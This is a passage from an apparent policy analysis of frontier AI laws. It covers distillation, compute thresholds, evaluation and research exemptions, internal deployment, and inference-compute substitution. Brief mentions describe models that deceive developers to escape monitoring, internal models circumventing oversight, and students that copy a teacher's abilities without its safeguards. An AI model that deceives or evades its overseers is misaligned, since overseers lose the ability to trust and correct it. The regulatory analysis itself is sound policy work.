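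Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, requiring upstream developers to reduce the risks of modification, and being ready to add narrow duties on downstream developers where upstream measures leave an unacceptable risk. I find this order convincing for the removal of safeguards, where compute tests fail and the original developer can do the most. It is less convincing when a firm spends tens of millions of dollars making a model more capable, because that firm can afford to test the result and the original developer cannot test it in advance.

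## Should a model trained on another model's outputs inherit its legal status?

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, whereas distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs and copies no weights. The student can therefore be a separate model with its own small training run. It may stay below every compute threshold and still do much of what its teacher does. Lawmakers can treat such a student as a new small model or as another version of the teacher. New York chose the second approach in 2025 and dropped it in 2026.

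### How ability passes from teacher to student

In ordinary pre-training, the student's error on each token depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the teacher supplies its own probability for every possible next token, and the student's error becomes

error = −Σ p(k) × log q(k)

where p(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, q(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", a web page gives the student one word, Canberra. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and "banana" almost nothing, which also teaches the student which wrong answers are nearly right. Each token carries more information, so the student needs fewer of them.

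Customers of a commercial model normally see only its text, not its full probabilities, but they can still collect its answers and fine-tune a student model on them. This works especially well for reasoning, because a developer using reinforcement learning must run many failed attempts before the model finds methods that work, while a student can learn from the successes alone.

In January 2025, DeepSeek tested smaller open models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead, without R1's outputs, solved 47.0%. The smallest fine-tuned model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9%. These scores cover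 only mathematics, but they show that training on a stronger model's outputs can improve a model more than extensive reinforcement learning without them, and that small models trained this way fall well short of the stronger model.

Also in 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. This figure doesn't include pre-training the open model, which another developer had already done.

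Pistillo and Villalobos drew on work published up to 2024 for the rule of thumb that training a student model takes about a tenth of its teacher's compute. One of their examples is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Their other examples vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best students needed 60% less compute than models that performed as well but were trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, a student used 50 times less compute than usual. Some of the figures measure how much smaller the student was, not how much compute it saved. The tenfold figure is a reasonable summary of that period but a weak basis for a legal formula.

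### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined a frontier model in two ways when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, whatever the distilled model cost. The test for which developers had duties included a separate $5 million minimum.

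The New York State Senate moved that minimum into the definition in the version of the bill that the legislature passed in June, so a student counted only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill also narrowed "compute cost" to the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could cover students trained with less than a twentieth of the compute in the main threshold. It excluded experiments like Muennighoff's, which would cost about $14.

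The bill defined knowledge distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Each part of the definition left a way out:

- A student as large as its teacher didn't count, because it had to be smaller.
- Reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts arguably isn't supervised learning.
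- A student that copied only its teacher's skill at hacking might not have "similar" capabilities overall.
- A student of a student escaped, because the teacher had to meet the first definition, the one based on 10^26 operations.

The clause would probably have missed DeepSeek, although Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that it was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek covered by the law. DeepSeek released V3 about two months before Grok 3 became the first model on the market to pass 10^26 operations, so V3 is very unlikely to have had a qualifying teacher. Duties also applied only to a "large developer" that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, so it would have needed about 18 such runs, each with a qualifying teacher, to pass that threshold. In practice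 the clause mainly covered companies that had already spent heavily on frontier models, the same companies that own the teachers.

According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a draft before signing the bill in December 2025. The draft replaced the bill's text with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, which has no distillation clause. She signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026. The original law took effect on 19 March, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), so its distillation clause may have been in force for about a week.

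The public reasons concerned the bill as a whole. In her approval message, Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity (New York Law Journal, 2025). That criticism does apply to the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed alignment with California because it would reduce the "patchwork" of rules that companies face across states. An unnamed source who had seen the governor's changes told Lapowsky that dropping the distillation clause "just let China off the hook". That complaint seems exaggerated given the $100 million test.

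### What the remaining text covers

The New York State Legislature adopted California's way of counting compute, which includes the training behind "a preceding foundation model". A student model that starts from untrained weights has no preceding model in this sense, so its teacher's training doesn't count. If a developer instead removes part of its own 10^26-operation model and retrains the rest into a small model, that is plausibly a material modification. In that case, the original run counts and the small model is a frontier model. The two methods could produce models of the same size and ability, but the law would cover only the second.

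The law still covers the teacher even if only the company uses it. A large developer must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. But it does not have to issue a transparency report when it releases a student below the threshold.

The rewrite also removed two less noticed provisions that bear on distillation. The 2025 text required developers to test whether a model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. It also listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among the incidents developers had to report if there was evidence of increased risk. A large campaign to copy a model through fake accounts might have qualified as a reportable incident. The new definition of an incident covers stolen or altered weights only if someone is hurt, and it doesn't mention copying through outputs.

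### Three students and four rules

Suppose three companies each release a model that has used less than 10^26 operations.

Elm trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. The teacher has a trillion active parameters and generates 3 trillion tokens of training data, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Elm then trains a student model on that data with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so generating the data and training the student take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

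Fir trains its own model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It also buys 20 million answers from a rival's paid service. The rival's model is the same size as Elm's teacher and also took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The rival used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to generate the answers, at 2,000 tokens each.

Gum trains with 2 × 10^25 on ordinary web text, an unknown part of which other people's models wrote.

| Rule | Elm | Fir | Gum |
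|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit the teacher's status | Covered | Covered | Covered if anyone can identify a qualifying teacher |
| Add the teacher's compute | Covered, at 2.1 × 10^26 | Covered if the rival's training counts; not covered if only the answers do | Impossible to calculate |
| Cut the threshold to 10^25 for distilled models | Covered only if generating the data counts | Covered | Covered if web text counts as distillation |
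| Test the student's abilities | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

Inheritance works best in Elm's case. Pistillo and Villalobos call an unreleased teacher an "incognito" model, and propose regulating its student whenever the teacher is above the threshold. Elm already has duties for the teacher and knows exactly how it made the student, so reporting on the student too would take little extra work. The rule depends on someone finding out about the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that it works only if authorities check for unreleased models. Under the state laws, Elm would breach its existing duties by hiding the teacher, so a whistleblower would have a specific violation to report. In the EU, Elm's student would pass the 10^25 threshold even without inheritance, because the European Commission counts computing used to generate private synthetic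 data.

Adding a teacher's compute to its student's gives odd results near the threshold. If Elm's teacher had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, the teacher would fall below the threshold, but its less capable student would be above it at about 1.02 × 10^26. Ancestry can also be circular. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* criticises the low cost reported for DeepSeek-V3 because it left out the training of V3's teacher, R1. But the R1 that DeepSeek released was built on V3, which had learned from an earlier model in the R1 series. Any rule that adds up ancestors' compute has to avoid counting the same training twice.

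Whether Fir is covered depends on what counts as "the teacher's compute." *Practical Principles* would count the compute used to train the teacher if the developer trained it, but only what the developer buys if the teacher is an outside service. Fir's purchase adds less than 0.3% to its total, although it may have made Fir's model much more capable. Counting the rival's entire training run would cover Fir, but Fir doesn't know how much compute that run used, and thousands of other customers use the same model. Under inheritance, Fir would only have to know whether the rival's model is a frontier model, which the transparency reports that state laws require would usually show.

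Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposal, the tenfold discount, covers Fir and requires knowing only that Fir had a teacher. But they don't set a minimum amount of teaching, so Fir's 40 billion bought tokens would cut its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 even if they were a fraction of one percent of its training data. The size of the discount is also uncertain. Their own examples include savings of 2.5 and 50 times, which would put the threshold at 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^24, and Fir would fall below only the first.

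Gum shows why a rule can't rest on the mere presence of model outputs in training data. Models have written so much public text that nearly every new model would inherit something, and the discount would lower the threshold for nearly all of them. A sensible rule would cover only developers that deliberately collect a particular model's outputs to train on. A developer could still try to disguise the collection by paying someone to publish the outputs and then "finding" them on the web, so the rule would also have to consider what the developer knew about their origin.

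Testing the student treats all three companies alike and doesn't require anyone to trace the teacher. It also covers a student that learned from a teacher just below the threshold. But the result comes only after training. Having students inherit the status of their own company's teachers, and testing the abilities of all other students, would therefore work better than applying any one of the four rules to every student.

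### What laboratories and the government said about copying

In 2026 most of the political argument about distillation was about theft. In February OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, and that OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers.

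The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its K3 model. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot hadn't replied to a request for comment.

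Johnson also describes Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, which involved 28.8 million interactions from 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks. Each account averaged about 27 interactions a day, no more than a busy programmer might have, so a company that examined accounts separately could easily miss the campaign.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as companies that had targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They also described distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", according to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities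 over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), an analysis by the policy institute IAPS. According to LegisLetter's summary, *H.R. 8283*, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as querying a closed-source American model to replicate it or train a competitor while getting round the owner's access controls. A closed-source model's weights are private, and outsiders can use the model only through channels the owner controls. The government would publish a list of foreign attackers and could impose sanctions on them.

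Critics objected to the definition because it relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports their argument that such terms are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. They suggested requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also wanted the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, since the government might otherwise depend on accusations from AI companies.

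Congress hadn't passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a smaller bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on countering such attacks.

These measures protect the teacher's owner, while safety rules concern what the student can do. FDD Action (2026), which supports H.R. 8283, says the bill doesn't restrict distillation that the teacher's owner has approved. On that reading, it wouldn't stop Elm from distilling its own teacher, even if the student could help someone attack a power grid. But a foreign company that used fake accounts to build a harmless translation model could face sanctions. Those sanctions wouldn't require anyone to test the copied model.

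The two concerns overlap in places. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) lists military use of extracted abilities among the dangers. A student can also acquire a teacher's skills without its safeguards, because the people who collect the answers choose which ones to keep. The teacher's owner may have the only records of who collected the answers. If owners had to report large extraction campaigns to a safety regulator as well as to national security agencies, the regulator could find out about students like Fir's.

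Ownership is also disputed. Johnson points out that American laboratories trained their own models largely on other people's work from the open internet, and that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits say they did so without consent or payment. A safety rule for student models doesn't have to settle that dispute, which is a good reason to keep the rule separate from the bills on theft.

### Objections to regulating students

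An inheritance rule would cover many harmless models. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that large AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved barely a third as many competition problems as R1 did, but a strict rule would give both the same status. Every later generation would also inherit that status, however small the model. A minimum compute cost, like New York's $5 million, would exempt most of these harmless models, but it would also exempt students built cheaply on strong base models. Covering those students would require an ability test or duties on whoever released the base model.

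The question is harder when the teacher model is unknown. Martindale reports that companies may be able to stop direct attacks but have much more trouble when someone buys other people's conversations with a model. A developer that buys training data from a broker may not know which model wrote it. If the law excuses ignorance, developers will avoid asking, but if it doesn't, small firms will be responsible for facts they can't check. Requiring sellers of training data to disclose which models wrote it, if they know, would help and would put the duty on the party with the best information.

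The strongest objection to inheritance is that it would burden research and open models. Academic groups and small companies use distillation to study capable systems without paying for a huge training run, and few of them have staff to write risk reports. Critics of H.R. 8283 asked for explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and inheritance rules raise the same concern. *Practical Principles* exempts free resources because anyone can already use them. That argument is persuasive when the student is weaker than its open teacher, but less so when the student runs on a laptop and the teacher needs a data centre, because the student then makes the ability available to people who couldn't have used the teacher.

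## Can evaluation and research exemptions become a way around the rules?

An ability test could settle the legal status of a student model such as Fir's, and the largest developers already have to run such tests. Some of the laws that require evaluation also exempt access to a model for evaluation, and the EU exempts much research. These exemptions are reasonable because few people want a developer to have to publish a formal report before an outside expert can look for faults. But they also give a developer that wants to postpone its duties a reason to call a release a test.

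### What developers must test, and by when

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Its main commitments, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), require signatories to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on how they have used the model so far, including to develop other models.

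California's SB 53 gives the company more discretion. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large frontier developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, describes how it assesses models against them, and publishes a summary of the results when it deploys a model. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements and outside checks.

| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
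|---|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate | Providers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What they test for | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks, against the developer's own thresholds | As SB 53, with minimum requirements from the Commerce Department |
| When results are due | Before release, to the AI Office | Before or at deployment, to the public | As SB 53 |
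| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer describes how it uses them | Yearly audit; for the very largest, a licensed body reports at least every six months |

In both American texts, a developer can publish its results at the moment of release, so outsiders have no chance to object beforehand.

### Testing one version and releasing another

A test result is useful only if it describes the model that people can use. In April 2025 Meta released an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, whose weights it had not published. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, but many readers missed it. When LMArena ranked the version that people could download, it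 came 32nd. The site's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed their rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Picking the best of many results inflates a score even without any tuning. If 27 equally good models each had a random error of about 10 points, the top score would on average be about 20 points too high.

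Meta broke no law, and the ranking measured popularity, not danger. In a safety report, a developer would instead be tempted to test a version that looks less dangerous than the one it releases. It could test a cautious version that refuses many requests, then release a more permissive one because customers had complained. It could also test an early version and add several weeks of reinforcement learning afterwards.

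SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers write their own criteria for what that means. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, ties the term to deployment, so it might not cover further training between the test and the release. Both texts prohibit false statements, except those made in good faith. SB 53 bars materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, while the FRONTIER Act covers every subject that the report must include, but only if the developer knows that the statement is inaccurate.

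A developer would probably violate either rule if it presented the cautious version's results as those of the released model, but might not if it described its tests accurately and didn't mention later training. Requiring the report to identify the saved copy that testers used, and to list any training since, would solve most of this problem. Requiring developers to repeat every test after every change would be excessive, because it would delay urgent repairs such as blocking a newly discovered way around a safeguard.

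### When access doesn't count as deployment

The first of SB 53's two exemptions for evaluation concerns incident reports. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exemption, the developers that looked hardest for deception would have to file the most reports. The exemption is fairly narrow, because it wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer during an ordinary coding test.

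The second exemption is wider. Under the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The FRONTIER Act has almost the same wording. The exemption lets a developer give a university laboratory or a government tester access to an unfinished model without first publishing a transparency report.

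Neither text limits how many people can take part. Suppose a large frontier developer called Hazel finishes a model and offers it free to 20 million people for six months as a "public test", then uses their ratings for more training. Hazel can argue that it made the model available mainly to improve it, and can cite the ratings as evidence. The users' purposes, such as finishing homework, arguably don't matter, because the definition concerns the purpose of giving access.

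OpenAI launched ChatGPT in much this way, releasing it in November 2022 as a free "research preview" to gather feedback. The label was sincere, but the preview was also a very successful product launch. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later.

If a court accepted Hazel's argument, Hazel would not have to publish a transparency report during the test. The law's provisions on internal use wouldn't cover the test, because 20 million members of the public aren't internal users. Hazel would have to review its risk assessments before deciding to deploy the model or use it extensively inside the company, but on its argument a public test is neither. Its regular summaries to the state cover only internal use. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements.

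A court might well reject the argument. Because the rule says "primary", a judge could weigh Hazel's purposes and infer the main one from its advertising and from how little of the data it used, much as the FDA infers a drug's intended use from how the seller markets it. But a ruling would probably come long after the test was over.

The EU's rule is harder to evade because it depends mainly on who can use the model, which an inspector can check, and much less on the developer's reasons. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. But supplying a model for use in the course of business counts as making it available on the market, even if users don't pay. Hazel's test would therefore be a release if it included European users. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article for health managers, adds that the exclusion doesn't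 cover testing in real-world conditions.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act's research exceptions often don't fit the way machine-learning researchers work, so its rules can apply even to honest researchers. For example, a university group that shares a model online to get comments may have put a product on the market.

### Models that stay inside the company

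A developer can also avoid deployment by not releasing its model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. During such a period, a company can use the model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Pistillo describes concerns that this could speed up AI progress until people can no longer understand or control the results.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use more explicitly than the EU does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes their provisions as nearly identical. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They also send the state regular summaries of internal risk, which are confidential.

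These duties have weak points. The review before internal use applies only if the company uses the model "extensively", a term the law doesn't define. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that did no assessment could claim it had nothing to summarise, although it would then have trouble showing it followed its framework. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of risk assessments for internally used models among the bill's amendments. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act defines "third party", so a company could try to treat contractors and the staff of its affiliates as internal users.

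The FRONTIER Act would be stronger in some respects. Large developers would have to review their assessments before any internal use, extensive or not, and publish a summary of "an assessment", which implies that one must exist. The licensed bodies that assess the very largest developers would also have to consider internal use. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to suspend work on a model would cover its internal use. By default, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't keep using a distilled copy. But the bill drops its June predecessor's requirement that large developers' frameworks explain how they manage internal risk. Large developers that are not among the very largest would have neither that duty nor the continuing outside assessment.

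It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model that never leaves the company. The Act covers providers who put AI *systems* into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose *models*, it mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that a company could use this difference to argue that the Act does not cover an internal model.

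*Recital 97*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, supports the other side. Under it, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. An internal coding assistant is plausibly such a system. The recital also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The dispute is therefore over whether training the next commercial model is essential to providing a product. For a company whose product is AI models, it seems clearly essential.

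The company might then claim the research exemption, which covers models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act separately excludes "product-oriented" research, but only until the system or model enters service or reaches the market. A model that helps to build commercial products, or that also screens job applicants for the company, would therefore be unlikely to qualify. Pistillo reads the provisions together in this way and concludes that the Act normally applies to internal deployment, but acknowledges that the question is open.

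The uncertainty matters less if the company later sells the model, because Article 55 and the code apply throughout the lifecycle, including the months before release. The gap is widest when a company never releases its best model.

None of these laws sets a minimum period for testing a new model before the company can use it to build a successor. A fixed wait would be easy to check, since access logs show when researchers first used a model. It would also apply equally to competitors, so no company would fall behind by being careful. But the law would have to define capabilities research (work to make AI more capable) so that staff couldn't avoid the wait by calling their work something else.

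### Development, use and the power of the states

Congress has to draw a similar line if it wants to override ("pre-empt") some state AI laws and keep others. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year halt to state AI regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a narrower discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would have let them keep regulating what happened after a developer deployed it.

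The compromise depended on the definition of development. The draft's definition included everything a developer does to a model before deployment, from choosing training objectives to evaluating the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Many state laws cover both development and deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law. The law's rules on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a requirement to change how the company trains or tests the model before release might not.

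Suppose a state requires companies to test whether a chatbot responds safely to suicidal users, and to show those users a crisis line. The test takes place before release, so it looks like development, while the crisis line is shown when people use the chatbot. If the testing requirement were struck down, the state could punish a company for a dangerous chatbot but could not require the company to test it. Updates make development and use even harder to separate, because a company may be training the next version of a chatbot while millions of people use the current one.

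The Future of Privacy Forum expects that the clause would have most affected state frontier laws such as SB 53. But the duty in those laws to report incidents after release concerns a deployed model, so California could have argued that this duty survived. The draft also had no compute threshold for this purpose, and it treated anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. So a state rule requiring hospitals to test the diagnostic models they had fine-tuned could have been blocked too.

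The draft made matters worse by defining "deploy" twice. For transparency reports, the definition excluded access for developing or assessing a model, even if that was not the primary purpose. For pre-emption, "deploy" meant making a model available for use, with no exception for testing and no mention of a third party. Hazel's public test would therefore have been deployment under the second definition but not the first, so states could have regulated it before the federal duty to publish a report applied. On a literal reading, even staff use inside the company might have counted as deployment under the second definition and left states free to act.

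Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different complaint from one safety group, which thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, abandons the general line and overrides state laws only on particular subjects, such as outside audits. It also expressly protects state laws that shield children from AI harms, which would preserve much of the chatbot law in the example if it concerned minors. But one clause brings the old line back by letting states regulate those who deploy or use AI only if they impose no substantive duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. Unlike the override in the June draft, this one has no expiry date. Neither text is close to becoming law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none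 of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor.

### Limiting the exemption without losing the testers

Outside testing needs some exemption. If showing a model to ten independent experts brought the same duties as selling it, developers would rely more on their own staff, who have an interest in finding few problems. The exemption for investigational drugs shows that lawmakers can allow trials while limiting their size and barring companies from selling the product.

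A limit on numbers would stop Hazel most directly, but it has a cost. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of missing it in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance down to 5%, testers need

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

conversations. Finding a one-in-a-million failure therefore takes about 3 million. Hazel's users, at two conversations a day each, would reach that in under two hours. A limit of 10,000 testers at the same rate would mean 150 days.

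For the risks these laws address, the loss is smaller than the formula suggests. Ordinary users seldom try to make a model help with a weapon, and would not usually recognise a correct answer. A few specialists who deliberately test for that danger are likely to learn more about it than millions of ordinary users would. Large public tests mainly reveal everyday faults, which developers can also find after a properly reported release.

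A time limit is simple to check and stops a test from continuing indefinitely, but a company could restart the limit by renaming the model. To prevent this, the rule would have to count days and users from the first outside access to any version. A purpose test is still worth keeping because it excludes paid or advertised access, but on its own it lets developers decide whether they qualify, since they can always write a test plan.

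Requiring developers to register larger tests would add the most protection for the least burden. A developer could give access to, say, 100 outside evaluators without notifying the regulator. For a larger test, it would tell the regulator the model, the dates and the number of users, and could include up to 10,000 people for 90 days. If each person had two conversations a day, that would be enough to catch most failures that occur at least once in 600,000 conversations. Any test beyond those limits would count as deployment.

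Companies will object that a register could reveal unannounced products. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers whose deployments are confidential for security reasons send their reports to the Commerce Department and publish them later. The same treatment would work for tests. Once Hazel passed the limit, it would have to publish a transparency report, and under SB 53 this can be part of the model documentation that large developers usually publish anyway.

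## What happens when a rule covers one stage and the work moves to another?

A developer that does more of its work in a stage the rule leaves out doesn't have to argue that it qualifies for an exemption, as it would if it called a release a "test." If a city taxes buildings by the width of their street front, owners will put up narrow, deep houses without breaking any law. In the same way, a company facing a limit on training compute can use more compute when the model answers users, enlarge a model it already has, or rely more on reinforcement learning.

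### Spending more when the model answers

A model's training compute and its running cost are linked. The Chinchilla study suggested training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Putting D = 20 × P into the architecture formula gives

C = 6 × P × 20 × P = 120 × P².

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore have about 91 billion parameters, and at 2 FLOP per parameter it would use about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. A model trained with 100 times as much compute would be ten times as large, so it would use ten times as many FLOP per token.

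A developer can instead keep the smaller model and use more compute on each answer, for example by generating hundreds of attempts and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Epoch AI research from July 2023, which found that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on an answer makes up for about 100 times less training compute. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. A program can often check mathematical answers and code, which makes it worthwhile to generate very many attempts.

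These rates are rough because they come from older models and from experiments that weren't designed to measure the trade-off. A 2024 coding experiment, which Pistillo and Villalobos also use, gave a similar result: 1,000 times more inference improved performance about as much as somewhat more than 100 times more training compute. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models to make good use of extra inference, so the 2023 rates may understate how much it helps today.

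The rates suggest that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26, the threshold in the American laws. Whether that saves money depends on how many answers the developer needs. Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long and the smaller model uses 1,000 times its normal inference:

extra inference per answer ≈ 1,000 × 1,000 × 1.8 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP

training compute saved ≈ 10^26 − 10^24 ≈ 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

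9.9 × 10^25 ÷ (1.8 × 10^17) ≈ 550 million answers.

A popular chatbot gives that many answers in a day or so, which makes the swap a poor way to run a mass-market product. But each answer costs only about 20 cents at $2 per chip-hour, so 1,000 very good answers cost about $200. The swap is therefore most attractive for the uses that worry safety regulators most, such as a laboratory using a model privately for its own research or a criminal planning a single attack.

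Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP used 10^14 FLOP per token instead of 10^11, the law would treat it as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. (Their example uses 10^15 FLOP per token, which doesn't match the thousandfold increase they describe.) They acknowledge that enforcement would be hard in mathematics and coding, where hundreds of models trained with far less compute could qualify.

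The proposal would also take away the early certainty that a compute threshold gives developers. A developer can change the amount of inference at any time, and if the model's weights are published, each user chooses the amount. The same model could therefore be below the threshold when one company runs it and above the threshold when another does. Tools cause the same difficulty. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model a far more capable programmer by connecting it to outside software and data, with no additional training.

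### Enlarging a model that already exists

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger one. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed experiments with several versions of this technique and found that it saved 20% to 76% of the compute.

One method reused models half the size of the new ones and saved 44.7% for the language model BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium. The largest saving, 76.4%, was for an image model. All of these models have well under a billion parameters, and the savings may not be as large for a model a thousand times bigger.

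But even the smallest saving could matter near a threshold. A 20% saving would reduce the compute for a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch to 9.6 × 10^25, which is below 10^26. With a 76% saving, a developer could stay below the threshold with a model that would otherwise need 4 × 10^26.

Laws that count the training behind inherited weights already prevent a cruder version of this, in which a developer trains a small model, expands it and counts only the second run. These laws don't account for the compute that expansion saves. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. But expansion is only one of many ways to train more efficiently. A special threshold would push developers towards other methods, and inspectors would have to find out which method each developer had used. Lowering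 the general threshold as training becomes more efficient would cover all these methods.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

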